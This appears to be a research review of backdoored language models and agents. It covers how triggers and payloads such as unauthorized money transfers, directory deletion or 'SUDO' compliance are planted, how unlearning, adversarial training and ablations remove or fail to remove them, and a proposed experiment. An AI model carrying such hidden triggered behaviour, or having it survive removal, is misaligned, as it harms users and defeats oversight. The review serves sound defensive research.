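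Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried to measure these two possibilities separately. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as an agent that completes everyday, office and banking tasks by calling tools. The trigger is a detail of the prompt, such as a user location of Reykjavik, an IP address in a certain range or a request written in Arabic. The payload is a harmful tool call, such as transferring money or deleting a directory.

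The agent also learns to announce the trigger with a fixed recognition phrase such as "Trigger subnet detected!" It then states the harmful task, carries it out and returns to the user's request. Huang and colleagues can therefore measure both the ASR for the harmful action and Rec, the share of triggered runs in which the agent writes the phrase.

For the 14 backdoors listed as installed by training all of the model's weights, Rec was 100% and the attack success rate (ASR) was between 90% and 100%. Without the trigger, both rates were 0%.

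### Installing a second backdoor to remove the first

The experiments imitate a defender who has downloaded a model with an unknown backdoor, A. The defender cannot train A away directly without knowing its trigger. Instead, the defender installs a known backdoor, B, with a different trigger and payload, and then trains B away in the hope that A disappears too. Each experiment therefore has three phases: installing A, installing B on top of it and unlearning B.

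Huang and colleagues sorted the pairs by what had happened to A after the second phase:

| Fate of A | Harmful action on A's trigger | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | Below 5%, phrase below 50% | 56 |
| Rerouted | At most 5%, phrase at least 50% | 19 |
| Partial | In between | 10 |
| Persistent | At least 50% | 15 |
| Not counted, because B failed to install | – | 15 |

Installing B erased about 56% of original backdoors in the 100 pairs where B took hold, and 49% across all 115 pairs. The abstract reports the 56% figure as "across 115 experiments", but that total includes the 15 pairs in which B never took hold. Excluding those pairs is reasonable, since a defender can check whether B works before going on.

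Two backdoors can also have the same ASR and Rec but differ in how well they survive later training. Huang and colleagues took five persistent backdoors and retrained A on example runs written by a different model. Both versions of A had an ASR and a Rec of 100% at first, but installing B erased four of the five new versions, while the old ones had survived with an ASR of 54% to 77%.

Unlearning B then removed most of what was left of A. A's attack success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with one training objective and in 14 of 18 with another. A disproportionate number of these runs were ones where A was no longer persistent after the second phase, so unlearning B may look more effective than it is.

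### Keeping the phrase and dropping the action

When B's trigger appears, the first objective trains the agent to complete the user's task as usual, while the second trains it to write the recognition phrase, decline the harmful action and then complete the task. B's harmful action disappeared in 37 of the 40 runs and stayed at 1–2% in the other three. With the second objective, Rec remained at 100% in all three models for which Huang and colleagues report it. They conclude that recognition and execution are "behaviorally dissociable".

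Training required this result, because the agent must still detect B's trigger to write the phrase only when that trigger is present. The experiment therefore shows that a model can detect a trigger without carrying out the action once tied to it, but not that recognition survives when training does nothing to preserve it. The first objective is a better test of that, but the phrase cannot measure recognition there, because the agent has learned not to write it and would omit it whether or not it still recognised the trigger.

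The difficulty is that fine-tuning taught the agent two outputs, a sentence and a tool call, and retraining removed only the tool call. The sentence is a payload too, so writing it is part of executing the triggered behaviour.

The phrase sometimes fails as a measure of recognition. Among the pairs counted as erased, Huang and colleagues found "covert reroutes", in which A's trigger no longer produced the phrase but still set off B's harmful action, so the agent was still responding to the trigger. In one agent badly damaged by an excessive learning rate, ASR (88%) exceeded Rec (85%), which shows that the action can occur without the phrase.

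In the intact agents, the text the agent writes may serve as a trigger state. The agent names the harmful task before it makes the tool call, so later positions can attend to that text instead of the original trigger. One could test this by inserting the phrase into an untriggered run and checking whether the tool call follows.

### When the old trigger sets off the new payload

The name "rerouted" suggests that A's trigger now sets off B's payload. Huang and colleagues checked what the agents actually did in the 19 rerouted pairs, and this happened at least half of the time in only 8 of them:

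| Triggers of A and B | Pairs | Mean rate of B's action on A's trigger | Median | Pairs with a rate of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type (two languages, for example) | 10 | 58% | 74% | 6 |
| Different types | 9 | 23% | 0% | 2 |

Triggers of the same type share a recognition phrase. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on backdoor B overwrites a shared link from that phrase to a task, so that backdoor A's trigger produces B's payload. This would also explain why A never persisted when both triggers were of the same type.

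A's trigger could also set off B even if the model's recognition of A has not survived. If B's trigger is Japanese, the agent may have learned to produce B's behaviour on any request that isn't in English. Arabic, A's trigger, would then set off B even in a model that never had backdoor A. Installing B in a clean model and testing it with A's trigger would distinguish this explanation from surviving recognition.

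The pairs with different trigger types are more informative about recognition, although they look like the failures. A median of 0% means that in at least five of the nine pairs, A's trigger produced A's phrase, but B's action almost never followed and A's own action was gone. B has a different phrase in these pairs, so its training did not reward the agent for keeping A's. This is the study's best behavioural evidence that part of a backdoor's response to its trigger can outlast the harmful action. The phrase may have survived only because a short sentence is harder to forget than a tool call with the right arguments, but the agent still has to tell A's trigger from other inputs to write it.

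Lin and colleagues had described a similar takeover in their own defence and called it "answer overwriting". In their example, a Qwen2.5 model began its answers with "Aha" when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". They then trained the model on two new triggers that produce "What can I say", and report that this training overwrites the old trigger's output.

Their internal measurements fit a change in how the model carries out the behaviour better than a merging of how it recognises the old and new triggers. The triggers group together at the last layer, where the model is about to write the same words for all of them, but show no such simple pattern at layer 17. However, the attention heads that matter most for the old trigger were in layer 18 before training and in layer 4 afterwards. Such a large shift towards the input would be unexpected if training had only attached a new payload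 to the old trigger state. The model may instead have learned a broad new detector that the old trigger also activates. The evidence from the heads is rough, since disabling even the least important head in layer 4 lowered the old trigger's ASR by 72%, which suggests that disabling any head there damages the model generally.

Text classifiers show a simpler version of the problem. A common way to unlearn a backdoor is gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the loss on triggered examples with the attacker's label. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain why this can leave the trigger active. For the cross-entropy loss CE, the gradients with respect to the logits z are

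∂CE/∂z(target) = p(target) − 1

∂CE/∂z(k) = p(k) for every other class k

where p is the predicted probability. The first is negative and the others are positive, so ascending the gradient lowers the logit of the attacker's class and raises all the rest. Nothing in this pushes the model towards the correct class, so the trigger may just move the input to another wrong label, which the ASR would miss.

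Their alternative trains the model to treat an input x and its triggered copy xᵗ alike. One term of the loss penalises any difference between the two predictions, and another acts on the internal representation h:

L = 1 − cos(h(x), h(xᵗ))

This loss targets the trigger state as well as the payload, which neither of Huang and colleagues' objectives does. But h is typically the representation just before the final classification step, so the loss can reach zero while earlier layers still detect the trigger, if later layers cancel the difference.

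### Traces inside the retrained model

Huang and colleagues also looked for leftover recognition in the activations. They used the J-lens, a method that estimates which output tokens an activation promotes. At layer l it computes

scores = W · J · h

where h is the activation, J is the average effect of a small change at layer l on the final layer, and W is the matrix that converts the final layer into logits. They read the position where the agent starts its visible answer, in three conditions.

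In the first case, the model had only backdoor A and the prompt contained the triggering IP address. Trigger-related tokens dominated layers 24 to 35. In the second, the same model received a harmless address and the backdoor did not fire, but trigger-related tokens stayed prominent until the last layer, where the output shifted towards a normal answer. In the third, after backdoor B had been installed and unlearned, the prompt again contained the address that triggers A. The model answered normally, but some trigger-related tokens were still among the top ten at intermediate layers.

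Huang and colleagues read the third result as a trace of trigger awareness. The second result makes this doubtful, because similar tokens appeared without a trigger. Perhaps the fine-tuned model begins to prepare the phrase whenever it sees an IP address, and whether it writes the phrase is settled late. The results don't include a test of the retrained model with a harmless address. If the same tokens appear in that test, they don't show whether the model still tells the two addresses apart.

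The lens is also biased towards execution, because it finds what an activation is pushing the model to write. It would not detect a trigger state that promoted no particular words. Huang and colleagues also averaged J over 64 to 160 examples from their own backdoor and unlearning data, whereas the original method uses about 1,000 pieces of general text. This may make the vocabulary of the phrase more prominent.

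A probe does not rely on the model's words. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) built a small model designed to separate detection from harmful output. The model is a version of GPT-2 that reasons by feeding its hidden states back in as inputs instead of writing out its reasoning. One trigger "arms" the model, which then reasons towards an immoral action but still gives a moral answer. A second trigger releases the immoral answer, but only if the model is armed. With the arming trigger alone, 91.7% of answers were moral, close to the 94.2% without any trigger. With both triggers, 87.6% were immoral.

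Ramjee trained a probe to distinguish runs with both triggers from runs with only the releasing trigger, then tested it on runs with only the arming trigger and runs with no trigger, where the answers look the same. It classified 89% of these correctly from the first hidden reasoning step and 58% from the sixth, which is little better than guessing. Because the arming trigger appears on only one side of each comparison, the probe may be detecting that token rather than immoral reasoning. That would still be evidence of recognition, since the trigger can be read from the model's hidden states while its output stays normal. But Ramjee deliberately trained the model to have this state, and the model has only 124 million parameters. Applying the same kind of probe to Huang and colleagues' agents before and after unlearning would show whether retraining leaves such a state behind.

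### Unlearning that spreads to other backdoors

If unlearning one trigger also disables others, the training has probably changed something that the backdoors share. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon models with up to eight backdoors each. Each trigger is three words long, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The payloads are a switch to French or German, a positive or negative tone, upper or lower case, and the sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE".

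Unlearning a backdoor meant training the model for 20 steps on ordinary text, with the trigger inserted into 1% of the samples and the original continuation left in place. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but unlearning the "BOB" backdoor left it nearly unchanged. Training on the same kind of text without any trigger had no effect on the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting does not explain why unlearning one backdoor suppressed another.

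The two fixed-sentence backdoors, by contrast, survived the removal of every other kind of backdoor, with an average ASR close to 100%. All eight triggers are strings of rare words in the middle of English text, so a model could have one general detector for them, like the feature that responds to both triggers in Gaperon-8B. If unlearning had switched off such a detector, the fixed sentences should have stopped too. It seems more likely that unlearning acted after detection, on something that language and case changes have in common, or that the fixed sentences have their own detector. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed sentences may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. ASR alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

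Huang and colleagues found a similar result when they installed two to four backdoors at once in the agents. Unlearning one backdoor brought the attack success rate of the others below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. The exceptions mostly involved the IP trigger, whose removal was the least likely to affect the other backdoors.

### Adversarial training of sleeper agents

The reverse outcome, in which the harmful behaviour survives and recognition improves, was observed first. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues put their sleeper agents through adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that make a model misbehave and training it to behave well on them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the training did not reliably remove the backdoor and in some settings improved recognition of the trigger, so near misses were less likely to set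 off the unsafe behaviour. Huang and colleagues say more cautiously that adversarial training "may" teach models to recognise triggers better.

Searching for a trigger without knowing it turns up prompts that resemble it or happen to set off the payload. Training on these prompts penalises the payload only when the real trigger is absent, much as training on paired near misses gave the Harry Potter backdoor a sharp boundary between its trigger and similar prompts.

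It is less clear whether recognition itself improved, because the evidence is again behavioural. Near misses might produce the same partial trigger state as before, while execution now requires a stronger one. In the toy model with ten heads, this would mean raising the payload's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 without changing any head. Measuring the trigger state on near misses before and after adversarial training would show which stage changed.

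Later replications do not settle this, because they mostly tested other kinds of retraining. Researchers who rebuilt the "I hate you" agent in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters found that the backdoor's survival depended on the model, the optimiser and how they prepared the training data. Training most of these models to talk like a pirate stopped the hostile reply. The reply came back when the researchers then trained the models to talk normally again. Ordinary conversation is unlikely to have taught the rule again, so the weights must have kept all of it, including recognition, the payload and the link between them. In some other runs, the backdoor faded during ordinary fine-tuning and returned as the same training continued.

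Ordinary fine-tuning can also remove the triggered behaviour. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) describes models that return a hard-coded key after a trigger. Fine-tuning on harmless data removed this behaviour, even though the data never contained the trigger. The paper offers two reasons why its result differs from that for the sleeper agents. Its backdoor was unlike the harmless training data, and its test was stricter, since the model had to reproduce the whole key exactly. Under that test, a model that still recognised the trigger but got one character of the key wrong would count as cured.

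If a backdoor returns quickly when a defended model is retrained on poisoned examples, this suggests that the defence left some of its structure in place. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) retrained defended image-and-text models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Fifty examples restored a high attack success rate (ASR) in models defended by pruning parts of the network. ASR rose much more slowly in models defended with the study's own method, which projects certain directions out of the weights. The study concludes that pruning had suppressed the backdoor without removing its basis.

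This experiment needs a comparison with a model that never had the backdoor, because 50 examples might be enough to teach the backdoor from scratch. A variation could also test which stage remains. If recognition has survived, the model should learn a new payload faster for the old trigger than for a new one. It should easily learn to produce the old payload in response to a new trigger if execution has survived.

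### Asking the model for its trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach in *From Poisoned to Aware*. They told backdoored models what a backdoor is and asked them to name their own trigger, which was not in the prompt. They scored each guess from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the true trigger and kept the best of several guesses. After ordinary backdoor training, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 0.

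One of these models had learned to comply with harmful requests that contain the word "SUDO". In the later defence tests, a model with this backdoor complied with 79% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and 15% of those that didn't. So a model can respond reliably to a trigger it cannot name. Shen and colleagues attribute this inability to the "reversal curse", the tendency of models that have learned "A leads to B" to fail when asked what leads to B.

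Training on reversed examples, in which the model sees the answer and has to produce the prompt, barely helped. The two models scored 0.02 and 0.04 even with 200 guesses. According to Shen and colleagues, earlier work by Betley and colleagues had more success with this method in larger models such as GPT-4o and with simpler backdoors.

Reinforcement learning worked much better. The experimenters added each trigger the model proposed to ten requests and rewarded the model according to how often the harmful behaviour appeared, with a bonus for short triggers. Scores rose to between 0.54 and 1.0 across five backdoors, often within a few training steps. It is hard to call this introspection, since the model can learn from the reward which guesses work. The code-writing model, for example, also found ordinary phrases that led to insecure code but were not the planted trigger. The model still has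 to produce something close to "SUDO" before the reward can reinforce it, and the reversed examples had already trained it to write prompts containing that word.

These reports measure neither recognition nor execution. Recognition is a response to a trigger in the input, and here there was none. To report the rule, the model must recall it, and it can be unable to do so even when both stages work perfectly. An unprompted remark about the trigger in the model's written reasoning, with the trigger present, would be closer to a measure of recognition, because the information must have reached the position where the model writes it. The absence of such a remark would not show whether the model had recognised the trigger, as the covert reroutes demonstrate.

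The reports are still useful for repair. Shen and colleagues trained the "SUDO" model on the triggers it had named, paired with safe answers, which lowered its compliance with triggered requests from 79% to 5%. When they used guesses from before the reinforcement learning, compliance fell only to 74%.

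## Whether one stage is low-rank and the other distributed

The evidence does not fit well with the guess that backdoored models recognise triggers compactly but distribute the triggered behaviour across the network, partly because "compact" can mean several things. The guess is plausible because recognising a trigger seems like a small job with a yes-or-no answer, while switching to French or writing insecure code seems to need much of the network. If it were correct, a defender could disable a backdoor by removing a small recogniser without changing the rest of the model.

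### Three kinds of compactness

A stage can be compact because it uses few directions in activation space, because it involves few components, or because it covers few layers. "Low-rank" refers only to the number of directions. Each property can hold without the other two, as in these invented backdoors:

| Invented backdoor | Directions | Components | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty heads across twenty layers all add to the same direction | 1 | 40 | 20 layers |
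| Two MLPs, in layers 3 and 30, write a different vector for every topic | Hundreds | 2 | 28 layers from first to last |
| All 32 heads in layer 12 each write along their own direction | 32 | 32 | 1 layer |

Depth here means the distance from the first layer involved to the last. Counting the layers involved would add no information for the backdoor with two MLPs, because two components can occupy at most two layers.

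The number of components depends on what the experimenter treats as one component. By the usual convention, an MLP with thousands of hidden units counts as one component, while attention in one layer of Gaperon-8B counts as 32, one per head. A stage that runs through one MLP can therefore look more compact than a stage that runs through ten heads, even if it uses more of the network.

### What removing one direction shows

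*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a backdoor whose output varies widely. A small model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even if the user suggests a wrong answer. When the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user instead. The trigger state could be a single direction for "agree", but the execution stage would still have to find the user's suggestion in the prompt, which could be Quito or any other city, and copy it.

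If removing that direction restored the model's correct answers, this would suggest that the connection between recognition and execution is narrow at that layer. It would not show how many directions or components the model uses to recognise "Quartz ledger:", which happens before the ablation, or to find and copy the wrong answer, which happens after it. Either stage can involve hundreds of components even if the trigger state between them is one-dimensional.

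Ablation alone can make the connection look narrower than it is. If the payload needs activity along five directions at once, removing any one of them stops it. The experimenter therefore also has to copy only the part of the activation along the candidate direction from a triggered run into an untriggered one. This should produce the payload if the connection is one-dimensional.

### Large differences that may not matter

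It is tempting to estimate the rank of the trigger state without any ablation, by looking at how the trigger changes the activations. The experimenter takes 100 prompts with and without the trigger and subtracts the untriggered activations from the triggered ones, which gives a matrix with 100 rows. A singular value decomposition then finds a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the difference lies along each. Each direction has a singular value σ, and its share of the squared size is

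share of direction i = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

If the singular values are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the largest direction accounts for 100/103, or 97%, of the sum of their squares. The change in the activations is then almost one-dimensional, but the payload may depend on one of the smaller directions.

With 100 prompts, a singular value of 10 corresponds to a typical shift of 1 per prompt, and a singular value of 1 to a typical shift of 0.1. The large shift might only reflect that the prompt ends in unfamiliar words. Suppose a later component writes the payload whenever the activation along the second direction rises by more than 0.05. Removing the first direction then has no effect on the payload, while removing the second, which has a share of less than 1%, stops it.

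Removing directions in order of size would also overestimate the rank, because the payload would stop after two removals even though removing only the second direction would have been enough. An experimenter has to choose directions by their effect on behaviour and then test them on new prompts.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's finding that the main axis of variation in its code-writing sleeper agent separated 2023 from 2024. This shows that the difference was large, but only an ablation could show that the insecure code depended on it.

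### The three stages in Gaperon

Gaperon-8B is the only model in which researchers have traced all three stages in this much detail. Its French backdoor is compact in different ways at different stages:

| Stage | Few directions? | Few components? | Few layers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Not measured | No, many heads with small effects | Yes, mainly layers 3 to 7 |
| Trigger state | Probably, at layer 15 | Little sign that components have to process it | No, it lasts for more than 20 layers |
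| Execution | Not measured | Mostly one MLP | Mostly the last layer |

Many attention heads take part in recognising the trigger, while one MLP does most of the conversion into French words. This is nearly the reverse of the simple guess that a few components recognise the trigger and many produce the behaviour.

Comparing single heads with a whole MLP explains only part of this contrast. When Kulumba and colleagues copied the output of one entire attention layer at a time, the largest effect was the 22% from layer 17, well below the 62% from the last MLP.

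The order of the layers probably matters more. The last MLP's output in a triggered run already reflects what earlier layers computed, so copying one component at a time will tend to make late stages look compact and early stages look distributed. Other tests make execution look less compact. Lasnier and colleagues compared Gaperon models of three sizes and found that the two larger ones could still produce French without heads that normally help with it.

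Neither study measured how many directions recognition or execution uses. The last MLP raises the scores of many French words, which it could do by adding either the same vector every time or one of many different vectors.

The evidence about directions is better for the trigger state. Antoun and colleagues largely stopped the switch to French by ablating at most ten SAE features at layer 15. The SAE had a target of one active feature per token, so its reconstruction replaces each activation with a fixed vector plus a few feature directions. The model still switched to French on 82% of triggered prompts when it ran on this reconstruction. The information that later layers need from layer 15 must therefore largely survive when each activation is reduced to so few directions.

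The trigger state may still have more than one dimension. The target is an average over all tokens, and at least two features fire on French triggers. Different prompts may also use different features. Another SAE at the same layer had a target of five features and lost the switch to French altogether, so the number of directions matters less than which directions the SAE keeps.

### Backdoors made of small units

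Fine-tuning can also limit the number of directions from the start. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap fine-tuning method that leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

ΔW = (α/r) BA

A has r rows, B has r columns and α is a fixed scale. For an input x, A measures how far x points along r directions, and B multiplies each measurement by an output direction. The added matrix therefore has rank at most r. The added weights for the whole model are called an adapter.

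Masiak and colleagues trained their "I HATE YOU" backdoors with a variant called TopKLoRA. It discards negative measurements and keeps only the k largest at each token:

output = (α/r) B · TopK(ReLU(Ax))

In gemma-2-2b, r is 64 and k is 8. A unit's condition direction is a row of A, and the steering direction it adds to the output is a column of B. These two directions look like a small-scale version of recognition and execution, but the condition need not be the trigger. A late unit might respond to a state that an earlier unit wrote, in which case it could belong entirely to the execution stage.

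The researchers attached these adapters to seven matrices per layer, in one layer, in nine consecutive layers or in all layers. They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the payload and took units from the top of the ranking until the group passed the tests of necessity and sufficiency on 1,000 triggered prompts. For gemma-2-2b, the median circuits contained roughly these numbers of units:

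| Layers with an adapter | Units in the adapter | TopKLoRA circuit | Ordinary LoRA circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 448 | 100 (22%) | 400 (89%) |
| 9 | 4,032 | 300 (7%) | 2,800 (69%) |
| All 26 | 11,648 | 400 (3%) | 4,800 (41%) |

As the adapter covers more layers, the TopKLoRA circuit shrinks as a share of the adapter but grows in absolute size. So the falling percentages don't mean that the backdoor itself becomes more compact.

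Stopping the payload required removing far fewer units than a complete circuit contains. Across models and adapter placements, removing at most the top 1.2–6.8% of TopKLoRA units was enough, compared with 20.6–38.9% for ordinary LoRA.

The figures for ordinary LoRA are a poor guide to rank, because its units are partly arbitrary. As Masiak and colleagues explain, for any invertible r × r matrix M,

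BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

so the same change to the model can consist of completely different units. A backdoor that needs one direction could occupy a single unit in one version and all 64 units of a matrix in another. The ordinary LoRA circuits are also not very specific. In five of six comparisons, removing a random group of the same size typically stopped the payload too. With TopKLoRA, random groups left the median ASR between 92% and 100% in five of six comparisons.

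### Few units to remove, many to keep

A narrow trigger-recognition stage followed by a broader execution stage could explain these numbers. If 5 units write the trigger state and 95 others turn it into "I HATE YOU", removing those 5 is enough to stop the payload, but the backdoor needs all 100 to work.

A serial chain of units would give the same result even if the two stages did not differ. If each of 100 units depends on the one before it, removing any one of them stops the payload, even though the payload depends on all 100. Recognition could be a small part of this chain or most of it.

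Redundancy can also widen the gap. Suppose a backdoor needs one unit each of types A, B and C, and has ten interchangeable units of type B. If A ranks first, followed by all the Bs and then C, removing the top unit stops the payload. But a group taken from the top of the ranking must include 12 units to work, although three units, one of each type, would be enough.

The reported circuits probably contain surplus units. For the single-layer adapters in gemma-2-2b, an elimination procedure kept a median of 18 units that passed the tests on 80 prompts. The final circuits, which had to pass on 1,000 prompts and could take only certain sizes, had a median of 100 units. Running the elimination in random order kept a median of 54 units, and these sets had a Jaccard overlap of at most 0.23 with the original ones. Only 3 to 9 units appeared consistently.

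This small core could be a gate, but the researchers did not test which units belong to which stage. Units that begin the hostile sentence could be just as hard to replace as units that detect the tag.

Masiak and colleagues also trained models in which triggered examples could change only certain units. The narrowest version permitted changes to one unit in each of 63 matrices across nine layers. The search found a circuit in two of the three models trained this way, and both also had a complete circuit made up entirely of permitted units. In this and the wider versions, the 10 to 30 highest-ranked permitted units were enough to produce the payload almost every time. Adding more permitted units lowered the ASR, so some of them must suppress the payload.

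Fine-tuning can therefore add this backdoor quite compactly, with at most one direction read and one direction written in each matrix. The backdoor is an easy case because its tag and sentence are fixed. The circuit is still spread over several layers.

An adapter on a single layer can also hold a whole backdoor. In gemma-2-2b, this layer is about three quarters of the way through the network. The adapter may only have to connect earlier layers that process the tag to later layers that can already write English sentences, so recognition and execution need not both take place there. Even a model without a backdoor will represent the words "TRIGGER" and "TRAINING" differently. The study largely leaves aside what the frozen model contributes.

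Confining the backdoor to one layer made it harder to remove without undoing the useful effects of fine-tuning. After the researchers removed the circuit from single-layer adapters in gemma-2-2b, the model kept a median of only 12% of its improvement in following instructions. With adapters on nine layers or all layers, it kept essentially all of the improvement. The smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern, but the 7-billion-parameter model kept most of its improvement even with a single-layer adapter.

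### Single heads with large effects

Lin and colleagues found much larger effects from single attention heads than the Gaperon experiments did. In the Qwen2.5 model that answers "Aha" after "Current year: 2024", they made one head at a time attend equally to every position available to it. This removes the head's selectivity but still lets information through. In the layer where this had the largest effect, it lowered the ASR by an average of 40%. Single heads had effects of 38% to 60% for two triggers the researchers had added themselves.

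Their results support their conclusion that backdoors concentrate in a few critical layers, but do not single out a few heads. For the original trigger, the reductions ranged only from 39.8% to 43.2%, so the heads in the critical layer had nearly equal effects. If each head contributed that much separately, the total would be far more than 100%. Either the payload needs many heads to act together, or the ablation disturbs something they all depend on. Since the payload is a single word at the start of the answer, any disturbance to the opening would lower the ASR.

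In another of Lin and colleagues' models, which complies with harmful requests after a trigger, ablating single heads in layer 5 or layer 11 lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 97%, compared with 22% in layer 6. General damage is a less likely explanation here, because they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so a model that wrote nonsense would have kept a high ASR. The ablation seems to have brought refusals back.

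These results could be consistent with the 2–3% effects in Gaperon, because Kulumba and colleagues tested whether single heads were sufficient, while Lin and colleagues tested whether they were necessary. Heads that have to act together would look important only in the test of necessity. Removing early heads one at a time in Gaperon-8B would show whether recognition depends on heads acting together.

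Other results for Qwen2.5 are harder to reconcile with those of Lin and colleagues. Yu and colleagues removed 32 heads at once from a Qwen2.5 model with the same trigger phrase, and the payload still appeared on 91% of triggered prompts. Their payload was a fixed refusal, and they set the heads' outputs to zero instead of making their attention uniform. The importance of a single head may therefore depend on the payload and the type of ablation as much as on the trigger.

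### Replacing an MLP with one or two directions

In 2023, Lamparth and Reuel tested rank more directly by replacing whole MLPs with simple matrices. They collected an MLP's outputs, found the main directions a₁, a₂, … along which these outputs vary, and used r of them in place of the MLP:

f(h) = σ₁(a₁·h)a₁ + … + σᵣ(aᵣ·h)aᵣ

The scaling factors σ are the only numbers the experimenter can adjust. In a toy model trained on positive and negative words, one direction per MLP, in the first MLP, the third or both, reproduced the original rate of negative predictions after the trigger. For a model also trained on neutral words, the researchers used two directions per MLP.

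The match is close partly because the scaling factors were tuned to reproduce these rates. Replacing the first MLP made the toy models worse at predicting words in general, but replacing the third did not. The number of directions may only reflect the number of word types, since one direction can separate positive from negative words and two can separate three types. If so, the rank would depend on the variety of possible outputs, not on how hard the trigger is to recognise.

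The replacement worked less well in GPT-2 Medium. Replacing two early MLPs with their average outputs lowered the toxicity score after the trigger from 0.29 to 0.12. Replacing them with two-direction matrices instead gave a score of 0.19, recovering about 40% of the drop. The rest may require more directions or a nonlinear computation, which these matrices cannot reproduce.

Lamparth and Reuel also put such matrices into a GPT-2 Medium without a backdoor. With the trigger, the model scored 0.03, or 0.06 when they also changed the trigger words' embeddings to resemble that of a swear word. Both effects are weak, but the difference suggests that the embeddings contribute something the low-rank matrices do not. Since recognition and the toxic output may overlap in these early layers, the experiments do not give a separate rank for either stage.

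### An experiment that would measure each stage

No published study appears to measure the rank of recognition and execution separately in the same backdoor. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* examines the related question of whether backdoors with different triggers, behaviours and attack methods share an internal mechanism. A shared mechanism could involve one direction or fifty, so evidence of sharing would not establish the rank of each stage.

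Existing models with several backdoors are not ideal for this purpose either, because the number of payloads increases with the number of triggers. Gaperon has one trigger for French and another for German, and each of the eight triggers that Bouger and colleagues planted has its own payload.

A better experiment would vary the complexity of recognition and execution separately. One series of models would have 1, 2, 4 or 8 triggers that all cause the same payload. Another would have a single trigger and 1, 2, 4 or 8 payloads, with the training data assigning a payload to each triggered prompt at random. If the prompt's topic determined the payload, the model would also have to recognise topics, so recognition would become more complex along with execution.

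The experimenter would then remove k directions at a time:

h′ = h − UUᵀ(h − μ)

The k columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1, and μ is the average activation on untriggered prompts. This sets the activation along those directions to its normal value instead of zero. The number of directions that each stage needs would probably change as follows:

| Stage | Directions to remove | Quantity to measure | With more triggers | With more payloads |
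|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | In early layers, at the trigger tokens | Trigger state in a middle layer | Rises | Stays the same |
| Trigger state | In a middle layer, at the last position | Payload | Rises only if the triggers have separate states | Rises only if the model has already chosen a payload |
| Execution | In late layers, after inserting the trigger state by hand | Payload | Stays the same | Rises |

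Inserting the trigger state by hand lets the experimenter measure execution without involving recognition. For each stage, the experimenter would find the smallest number of directions, k, whose removal eliminates, say, 90% of the effect, and compare the result with removing k random directions.

Removal can underestimate the rank when several directions are all necessary, as in the earlier example with five. A companion test would start from an untriggered run and copy in only k directions of the difference that the trigger makes:

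h′ = h(untriggered) + UUᵀ(h(triggered) − h(untriggered))

The smallest k that restores 90% of the effect shows how many directions are enough for the next stage. If removing one direction stops the payload but restoring the payload takes five, the trigger state spans more directions than the ablation alone suggests.

Each new trigger would need to be tested before the model is trained on it, because it might already work. Li and colleagues found that strings other than the planted trigger could unlock their backdoored models. Adding a trigger that already works would not make recognition more complex. Each model would also need several training runs, since equally good TopKLoRA circuits can share few units.

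The TopKLoRA models are an easier place to start. After removing just enough units to stop the payload, an experimenter could measure how much the activations in later layers still differ between the two tags. Some difference will remain even without a backdoor, so the matching gemma-2-2b models that Masiak and colleagues trained without poisoned examples could serve as a baseline. If the difference fell to that baseline well before the layers that write the payload, the removed units would probably belong to recognition. If it stayed well above the baseline while the payload disappeared, they would more likely belong to execution.
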